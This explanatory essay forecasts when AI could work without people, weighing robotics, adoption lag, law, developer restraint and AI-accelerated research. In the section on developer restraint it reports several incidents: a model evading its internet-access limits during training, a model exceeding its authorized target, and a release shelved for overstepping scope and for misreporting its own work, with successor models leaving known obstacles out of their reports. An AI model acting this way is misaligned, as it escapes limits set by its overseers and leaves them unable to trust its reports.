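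A car that stops and requests help hasn't made a dangerous mistake, so Waymo could become almost perfectly safe while its cars still need people. Similarly, people could presumably keep handling rare cases for years after robots do nearly everything else. Self-sufficient AI would have to handle those cases without people.

The comparison with cars is weak in several ways, however. A mistake on a public road can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a part in a fenced-off area only wastes the part, so companies can use much less reliable robots there. Waymo's system also only drives, while Cotra expects a single general-purpose system to learn a wide range of physical tasks, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. And an AI that could do every remote job could take over giving the cars remote advice, though it couldn't tow or clean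 them.

But Waymo could put its software into vehicles from an industry with a century of experience, while humanoid robots still need bodies that are cheap, durable and dexterous. They also have to be safe around people. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, because doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy in its movements by at least eight. This danger could slow the build-up while people and robots share workplaces, but it wouldn't limit an AI population if there were no people left.

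### The last 1% and the people on the spot

Lee expects machines to end up doing 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs. For most tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as a person places parts next to it or repairs it when it breaks. Companies would then expand production by adding both robots and people, and would have little reason to pay to automate the last few percent.

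The number of people still needed depends heavily on where the work is. If a factory has 100 workers and robots take over 99% of each job, one person could in principle do the rest. If 100 workers each look after a different remote pumping station, up to 100 people may still have to live nearby, each with almost nothing to do. That's why Lee thought an AI population would still need millions of people, while Cotra pictured a few thousand.

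Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. A 99% reduction would still leave hundreds of thousands, even without the problem of distance. Sending robots to remote sites could reduce this a lot, but only if they can handle whatever is wrong when they arrive, which is the general ability Lee doubts. For jobs that require this ability, 99% automation isn't much evidence that 100% is close.

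### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

A reliable robot would still have to know what to do. Lee gives the example of Taiwan's chip factories, where thousands of people know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on one machine. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable.

Lee questioned how much automating chip factories further would help. Machines probably already do most of the routine work, so replacing the remaining workers would save their salaries without making the factory much faster. Those workers are needed because machines sometimes break down in the middle of the night and someone has to know how to fix them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that plans to bring chipmaking back to the United States face a shortage of trained people. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that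 makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. The profit would come from building more factories, which Lee agreed would be valuable.

That concession weakens his argument somewhat. If know-how limits new factories, an AI that had learned it would be worth far more than the salaries it saved, so companies would have a strong reason to record what their experts do. Lee's thought experiment about every chip worker vanishing also assumes that nobody has recorded this knowledge. Self-sufficient AI also has to survive the sudden loss of everyone, but it could have spent years learning from them first.

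Cotra's fallback argument is that AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is less convincing for chips than for software, because a wafer takes months to pass through a modern factory. That limits how quickly even a very intelligent system could learn from finished chips, although it could run many trials at once and test individual steps much sooner. The less profitable suppliers are a bigger gap in her argument because, as Collier noted, there is less incentive to train an AI specially for each of their components. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics, so this part of her argument depends on the same progress in robots as the rest.

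### What would change their minds?

Both debaters named things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and of how many humanoid robots companies make. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, because that would mean the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall with production. If general-purpose robotics made no progress at all, she would expect the robot route to take longer but would still put some probability on the route through new self-copying machines.

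Lee would watch the number of robots, what they can do, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. He said a rapid takeoff in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Shipments have roughly tripled in a year, so by that standard he should already have moved a little towards Cotra. But he wanted numbers as a sign that humanoids were taking over work, and a robot that dances at a trade fair is weak evidence of that.

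Cotra and Lee would react differently to progress in specialized machines. Cotra would count any automation of chipmaking or power production as evidence for her view, and she wants someone to map the whole process and track how many people it still needs. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role. Counterpoint's analyst expects clearer growth for humanoids in logistics, electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027, which would be the first sizable test of whether they can do ordinary factory work.

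## Could slow adoption and withheld permission delay it?

Even a cheap, reliable machine can't take over work until a firm buys it, reorganizes its operations around it and lets it act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these steps will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

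### Four stages with different speeds

In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits the path from research to impact into four stages and gives an example of each:

1. Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters start using the products. For example, individuals create simple apps with AI.
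4. People and organizations adapt. His example is extreme personalization, presumably software that each user has made to fit their own needs.

The first stage can move within months, but the last moves only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. Benchmark scores measure progress in the first stage. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practice law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the lag to be longest where mistakes are serious. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already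 suspects an infection.

They also expect people to remain involved at the end of the process. They think human work will increasingly consist of specifying tasks for AI and keeping it under control. So they disagree with most of the forecasters above about the outcome as well as its timing.

The quality of new models neither supports nor refutes this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same logic, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores don't count against their view. Data on how firms use AI are a better test of it.

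### Why electric motors took forty years

The electric motor is the usual precedent for a slow last stage. The economist Paul David used its history in 1990 to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations by 1881, but according to David (1990), in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of his paper, puts the motors' share at about 50% around 1920, when the productivity gains began.

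According to HNN, a history site, one huge steam engine drove a factory's whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked their factories on several floors around it. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This "group drive" brought only modest gains. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then put machines in the order the work required, in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

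The old factories still worked, so tearing them down early was usually unprofitable. David found that the fastest-growing industries, including electrical machinery, had the most scope to electrify because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

I wouldn't rely on a date of 2062 for the payoff from AI, which comes from counting forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if we take it very literally. Where a factory had shafts and belts, an accounting firm has procedures, contracts and databases that it built for human staff. These are slow to change too, but a new competitor can start without them for much less than the price of a factory.

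### Adoption so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any business function. About 18% said yes in November 2025, according to Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. Among US firms, the odds for AI rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, or about 46% a year. If that continues, half of US firms will use AI by the end of 2029 and nine-tenths by late 2035. Because the two percentages behind these odds are rounded, the halfway date could fall anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031. The odds for electric motors grew only about 15% a year as their share of factory power rose from 5% to 50% over 21 years.

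This comparison overstates AI adoption, because the motor figures measure the share of power that was electric, whereas the Census figure counts any firm that uses AI at all. A firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its whole accounts department over to AI. The Census data are therefore evidence about the third of Narayanan's stages, but provide almost none about the fourth.

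AI companies have grown much faster than adoption has in the Census figures. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. The company's revenue more than tripled in the year to August 2026.

AI chatbots have spread quickly partly because people need only a browser to use them. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) points out that the web also spread quickly in the 1990s because computers and modems were already in place. Electric lighting, by contrast, needed wires in every street.

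Many people also use AI only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That share has surely grown since, but the gap between trying AI and relying on it is probably still large.

Finally, revenue can grow without many new customers. The share of firms using AI has been growing by about 35% a year. If all of OpenAI's revenue came from firms like these, their average spending would have had to more than double in a year for revenue to triple. $40 billion is only about half a percent of the $7.4 trillion that Erdil calculated for US jobs people can do from home.

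The data contradict the claim that firms take decades to try AI. They can't yet show whether firms take decades to reorganize around it, because hardly any firm has had capable agents for more than a year.

### Can AI workers skip the reorganization?

Firms had to rebuild for electricity because a motor is very different from a steam engine. They might not have to rebuild for an AI that behaves like an employee. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that GPT-6 Astra works in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to connect it separately to every application. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists uses such as updating customer records, organizing a calendar and filling in a tax form with software that firms already have.

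Replacing an employee with an AI and changing nothing else is like switching a factory to group drive. If David's history is a guide, most of the productivity gains would come later, when firms redesign the work around AI that can run at all hours and in thousands of copies. But full autonomy doesn't require those gains, because a firm where AI does every job is fully automated even if the work is organized as it was before. The owner would also save the salaries immediately, while a factory owner who switched to group drive kept all the workers.

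Employers can avoid reorganizing work around an AI only if it can do the whole job. Today's agents still do only parts of jobs. If an AI can do 70% of one, somebody has to separate that part from the rest, hand the work back and forth, and check it, and this arrangement may have to be redone when the next model can do 85%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore seems strongest for the partial automation of the next several years and weaker for AI that could replace a remote worker outright.

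Firms would still need time to trust an AI. They can't tell from a demonstration whether it will handle the worst week of the year, so they would probably run it alongside their staff first. This trial period is more likely to last a few years than a few decades, especially if a rival has already adopted AI.

### Liability and laws that require a person

Firms may also lack permission to let AI act alone, and liability makes doing so more expensive. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay.

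Suppose an AI makes a mistake in a share $p$ of cases, a human reviewer catches a share $s$ of the mistakes, each uncaught mistake costs the firm $L$, and reviewing a case costs $c$. Keeping the reviewer pays as long as

$$p\,s\,L > c$$

Suppose reviewing a case costs a firm $20, the reviewer catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, and each mistake costs $50,000. The firm should keep the reviewer until the AI makes fewer than one mistake in 2,000 cases. If a mistake costs only $500, the firm can drop the reviewer once the AI makes fewer than one mistake in 20. Liability therefore delays autonomy most in work where errors are expensive, such as surgery or structural engineering, and the delay shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

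Laws that require a human decision don't loosen in this way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, though with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit, once those rules apply. Under a California law in force since 2025, a health insurer must have a doctor or another qualified professional, not AI, make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

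A firm could try to comply by having one person approve hundreds of decisions a day, but that doesn't always work. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Even where this approach works, the firm still needs the person, so the job never becomes fully autonomous in practice.

Most of these rules protect individuals from decisions about them. They don't cover most work that people do at a computer, such as writing a company's software or designing its advertisements. Legislatures could extend the rules if unemployment rose, or repeal them if other countries pulled ahead.

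### How long did developers hold back in 2026?

AI companies can also withhold permission themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around the limits on its internet access. Training resumed eleven days later, on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will now keep these models off the internet during training until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. This restriction could cause a longer delay than the pause did, because it has no end date and agents need to learn to work online.

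In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, two months is a bit more than half a doubling.

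Better models don't automatically get more permission. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test where an earlier model did so 48% of the time, yet it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, though it may be milder this time.

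Some restrictions remain after release. OpenAI runs automatic checks that stop possibly unauthorized activity, and Fast Company Middle East reports that these can also interrupt legitimate work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) adds that stricter safeguards may hinder some security testing. Someone has to notice and restart an agent that stops unexpectedly, so such checks keep people involved even when the model could have finished the job.

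Competition limits how long a single company will wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that it would make sense to pace development. But Bloomberg describes them as in a heated battle for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's unilateral restraint has so far caused delays of weeks. A delay of several years would probably require a law or an agreement that also bound its competitors.

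### The AI industry as an exception

Cotra accepts that adoption can lag behind ability, but in Planned Obsolescence she guesses that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay it by no more than a couple of years in the industry that makes AI. That industry is lightly regulated and sells little directly to consumers. AI companies like new technology and already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier were slow, they could take over that part of the work themselves. By the time the last necessary ability arrived, earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work, so replacing them with better ones would be quick.

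The history of electricity partly supports her argument, since the electrical machinery industry was among those best placed to electrify early. Her argument is very convincing for AI research, where the company that builds the system also employs the people it would replace and can start using it months before anyone else.

This argument is weaker further down the supply chain. Power plants, mines and ports are heavily regulated in many countries, and an AI company that bought a power plant would still need the same permits as the previous owner. Lee similarly argues that even after a physical technology works, it takes time to build factories and get regulatory approval. A couple of years therefore seems plausible for AI companies and chip designers but optimistic for everything else that self-sufficient AI needs.

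### Which milestones would come later?

Full automation of remote work, HLMI and FAOL depend only on what machines could do. Slow adoption can therefore delay them only indirectly, if AI companies earn less money for research and learn less about how their systems fail in real workplaces.

| Milestone | Effect of slow adoption | Effect of withheld permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation of AI research | Small, because AI companies use their own systems first | Weeks or months so far, and longer only under a binding limit |
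| Full automation of remote work | Indirect, through less revenue and experience | Small unless the limits apply to training |
| HLMI and FAOL | Indirect, but larger, since robots need practice in real workplaces | Larger where testing is dangerous, as on public roads |
| Self-sufficient AI | Direct, probably several years | Direct, through permits for mines, power plants and factories |
| AI actually doing all the work | Direct, possibly decades | Could last indefinitely where the law requires a person |

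Slow adoption and withheld permission aren't good reasons to move Erdil's 2045 date later, because that is when he expects AI to be able to do all remote work. They matter more to someone who expects that ability in the early 2030s. If firms and governments then took ten or fifteen years to let AI do the work, people would still be doing some of it in 2045.

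## Could AI systems that do AI research bring it forward?

Slow adoption has little effect on AI companies' own research, because they can use a new system months before anyone else. If that system helps them build the next one sooner, forecasts based on the old pace of progress will give dates that are too late. This is the research feedback loop, in which each better AI system improves the research that produces the next one.

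Many people call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. Two researchers writing for METR (2026) found that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for feedback that accelerates progress, or for AI that improves itself without people. AI development already meets the loosest definition, because engineers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The date of full autonomy depends on how much faster progress gets, and on whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

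### When does the loop speed up by itself?

If AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed, more efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency would take more work than the last. Progress would accelerate only if the number of researchers grew faster than the work needed for each doubling.

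Let $r$ be the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from one doubling of research effort. To double efficiency again in the same time as before, effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The previous doubling of efficiency has already doubled the number of AI researchers, so each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, this number is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

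| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort ($r$) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

(The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the lengths change less from one doubling to the next, but the threshold is still 1.)

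The usual way to estimate $r$ is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take both to have roughly tripled each year, which puts $r$ at 1, the threshold. But the estimates of software progress they collect for the largest models range from 2.5 times a year for the initial stage of training to 10 times a year for the whole process. With inputs still tripling, $r$ could be from about 0.8 to 2.1, and ten doublings could take from about 20 years at the low value to about three at the high one.

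Even an $r$ of 2 wouldn't last forever, since there is a limit to how efficient software can get. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If those programs now use half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

The calculation above assumes that people have no part in the research. While they still do some of it, Amdahl's law applies. This is a rule from computer engineering for the speed of a process when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and does that share $s$ times as fast, the time left is $1-f$ for the people plus $f/s$ for the AI, so the whole process speeds up by

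$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Take a project that used to need 100 days, and an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person.

| Share done by AI | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Even a small share of work left to humans limits the overall speed-up. With 90% of the work automated, an infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 9 to 10, because the ten days of human work would remain. Automating the last tasks therefore adds the most speed. Automating the first half of the work raises the speed-up from 1 to 2, while automating the last 1% raises it from 50 to 100.

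Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The law somewhat underestimates how much companies can speed up, because they can move engineers from writing code to reviewing it. Ten people might then finish ten days of leftover work in one or two days. Reassigning people doesn't help as much when the work must be done in order or when only a few of them are good at it.

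### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model of how fast AI could move from doing some cognitive tasks to doing all of them. It has three main inputs:

1. The computation needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. His median was 10³⁶ operations, using the algorithms of 2020.
2. The gap between that AI and one that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess was that the full version needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
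3. The growth of effective compute, which depends on spending on chips and research, and on how much of the research AI does.

Crossing a ten-thousandfold gap takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, 3.7 years at twelvefold, and two years at a hundredfold. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold was possible. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to the research cut the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5.

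He gave a 25% chance that the crossing takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years, and 80% that it takes less than ten. These estimates assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and he said they weren't robust. He gave only a 30% chance of less than three years when counting from the point where AI can do 20% of AI research, because he expected AI to reach that point earlier.

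The answer depends mainly on the size of the gap between AI that can do a few human tasks and AI that can do nearly all of them. Davidson's argument for a small gap is based on a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model takes about ten times as much training computation. A fairly small increase in computation might therefore be enough to close the gap. On the other hand, AI's strengths are very different from ours, so it could do 20% of today's cognitive tasks long before it can do the rest, just as machines took over most of the work that people did in 1700 without getting close to doing all of it. The uneven results of current agents fit this second argument better.

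The original model put full automation of the economy around 2040. A later update, made when OpenAI's o1 was new, replaced Davidson's growth rate for effective compute of about 2.5 times a year with one of about 12 times, based on Epoch AI's data. That moved the date to late 2034. The update also assumed that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved the date to late 2028. About half of the total shift therefore comes from measured trends, and the other half comes from the 2.5% figure, which is very hard to check.

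The AI Futures Project divides the same transition into four stages: the automated coder, an AI that can do all of AI research, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than any human at those tasks. To get from the first stage to the second, AI needs to acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The need for people with good taste would still limit progress at the automated coder stage, so the feedback loop becomes much stronger once AI has taste too.

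### Experiments need chips

Even a million AI systems doing research would need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

How much this limits the loop depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose staff costs are a third of a lab's research spending. A standard economic formula for inputs that can partly replace each other then implies that research effort grows with the cube root of the number of researchers, so a thousandfold increase in researchers with the same chips would multiply research effort by ten. If instead every researcher needed a fixed number of chips, the extra researchers would add nothing. One attempt to measure which case is closer to the truth was inconclusive.

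With the cube root, $r$ would also have to be above 3, rather than 1, for the loop to sustain itself. But this assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for a useful experiment. If they reduce it as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the threshold falls back to 1. That seems plausible for small experiments, but less so for tests that must be nearly as large as the final training run.

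More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the two loops together can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. The second loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centers.

### Research is messier than coding

A public contest to train a small language model faster, which METR also used to test agents, gives some support to Erdil's objection that a researcher's job is much more than writing code. Human contributors had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, and The Decoder reports that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Writing code faster reduces the time spent on failed ideas too, but choosing better ideas would help more.

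Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are now several months behind the best ones. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to score automatically, which is where developers have the most trouble training models.

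AI might therefore speed up some parts of research enormously and others hardly at all. If two steps of a training method use equal resources, reducing one step's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining parts.

### Can a million researchers share the work?

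Most models of this feedback loop assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in a July report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If two teams do the same work, the second result adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

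Some research also has to happen in order. If a project needs 20 two-week rounds of experiments, each based on the one before, it takes 40 weeks no matter how many researchers work on it. More chips allow more such projects to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten any one project.

Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as quickly as the supply of research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of research effort but faster than the technology being researched, progress still explodes, but later. If it only just supports ordinary exponential growth, automating research could make progress permanently faster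 without making it accelerate forever.

Nobody knows which of these is right. AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump. But copies of one model also share its biases, so they tend to have the same ideas and miss the same ones. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and looking for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work.

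His argument is better evidence about the later stages of the loop than about the next few years. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than the difficulty of dividing the work has, and still expects automated research to speed up progress greatly.

### How much faster did AI research get in 2026?

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of automated research. By its count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Los Angeles Times says this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post that the share was under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

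Amdahl's law shows that this share can't explain a large acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by only 35%. Most of any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74%.

After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the evidence came from unreleased models. An earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno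 a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7.

This partly reconciles METR's estimate with Anthropic's own. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling due to AI, and thezvi reports the company's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5 times. The overall pace could therefore have doubled even if AI alone had a smaller effect.

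The effect was probably larger on software research than on overall progress. Suppose software and training computation each used to provide half of the progress. If the total doubled while computation contributed the same amount as before, software's contribution must have tripled.

Employees' own estimates are far higher than any of these numbers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal polls. Even if they were accurate, by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up of 45% of the research process would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

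Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's output has more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Researchers may also now ask for code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before, which is probably worth less.

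The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. That is evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

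The evidence could overstate or understate the acceleration. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But Anthropic's public statements may be too cautious. METR said the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

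### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

The pace can double without the loop sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With an $r$ of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

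The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. An improvement from outside it, such as a new idea from a person, leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large, which lead to others 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together with the original improvement, these add up to 2.5 times its size. Given enough time, even a loop this weak could more than double the progress that comes from people and new chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes loops that can sustain themselves from those that can't, using a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. It shows that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible.

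The calibration depends heavily on the estimate of $r$. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% already exceeds. If it has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and their data predate METR's November report. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it said it wasn't confident in this finding.

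Even a constant speed-up would bring a forecast of 2045 forward by years. Erdil made his in April 2025, when progress was still at the old pace. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the full automation of remote work is still 18 years away at that pace. It would then arrive around 2041 if progress were 1.3 times as fast, 2036 if it were twice as fast, and 2033 if it were three times as fast. These dates assume that progress speeds up equally on every remaining obstacle, but AI's ability to run a messy project for months could easily improve more slowly than its performance on the well-specified tasks that METR measured.

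Some extrapolations give much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The second step is the weak one, because tasks that Claude leads still have a supervisor, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the ones that AI does worst.

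### Would the loop reach physical work?

A loop in software could run inside data centers, so it wouldn't directly automate physical work. Davidson's three years cover only cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check and could accelerate on their own, while abilities that depend on scarce real-world data lag behind. Nursing and electrical repair seem like clear examples of abilities that would lag.

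Better software would still help robots, since it could control existing bodies more skillfully, learn from fewer demonstrations and design better hands. That might bring high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) sooner, since neither depends on how many robots exist. But somebody has to build and test each new hand. Trammell illustrates this limit with a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement.

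Self-sufficient AI also needs robots. If humanoid production doubles every year, the total would not reach 100 million until 2036. AI that had finished automating remote work in 2030 might speed this up by designing simpler robots and better factories, but it would start with the mines, machine tools and power plants that existed then.

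## Would full autonomy come gradually or suddenly?

Full autonomy would come gradually if years of large, visible partial automation came first, and suddenly if AI had much weaker effects until shortly before it could do all the work. Research inside AI companies could accelerate for years before it changed much elsewhere, or its effects could spread through the economy as it accelerated.

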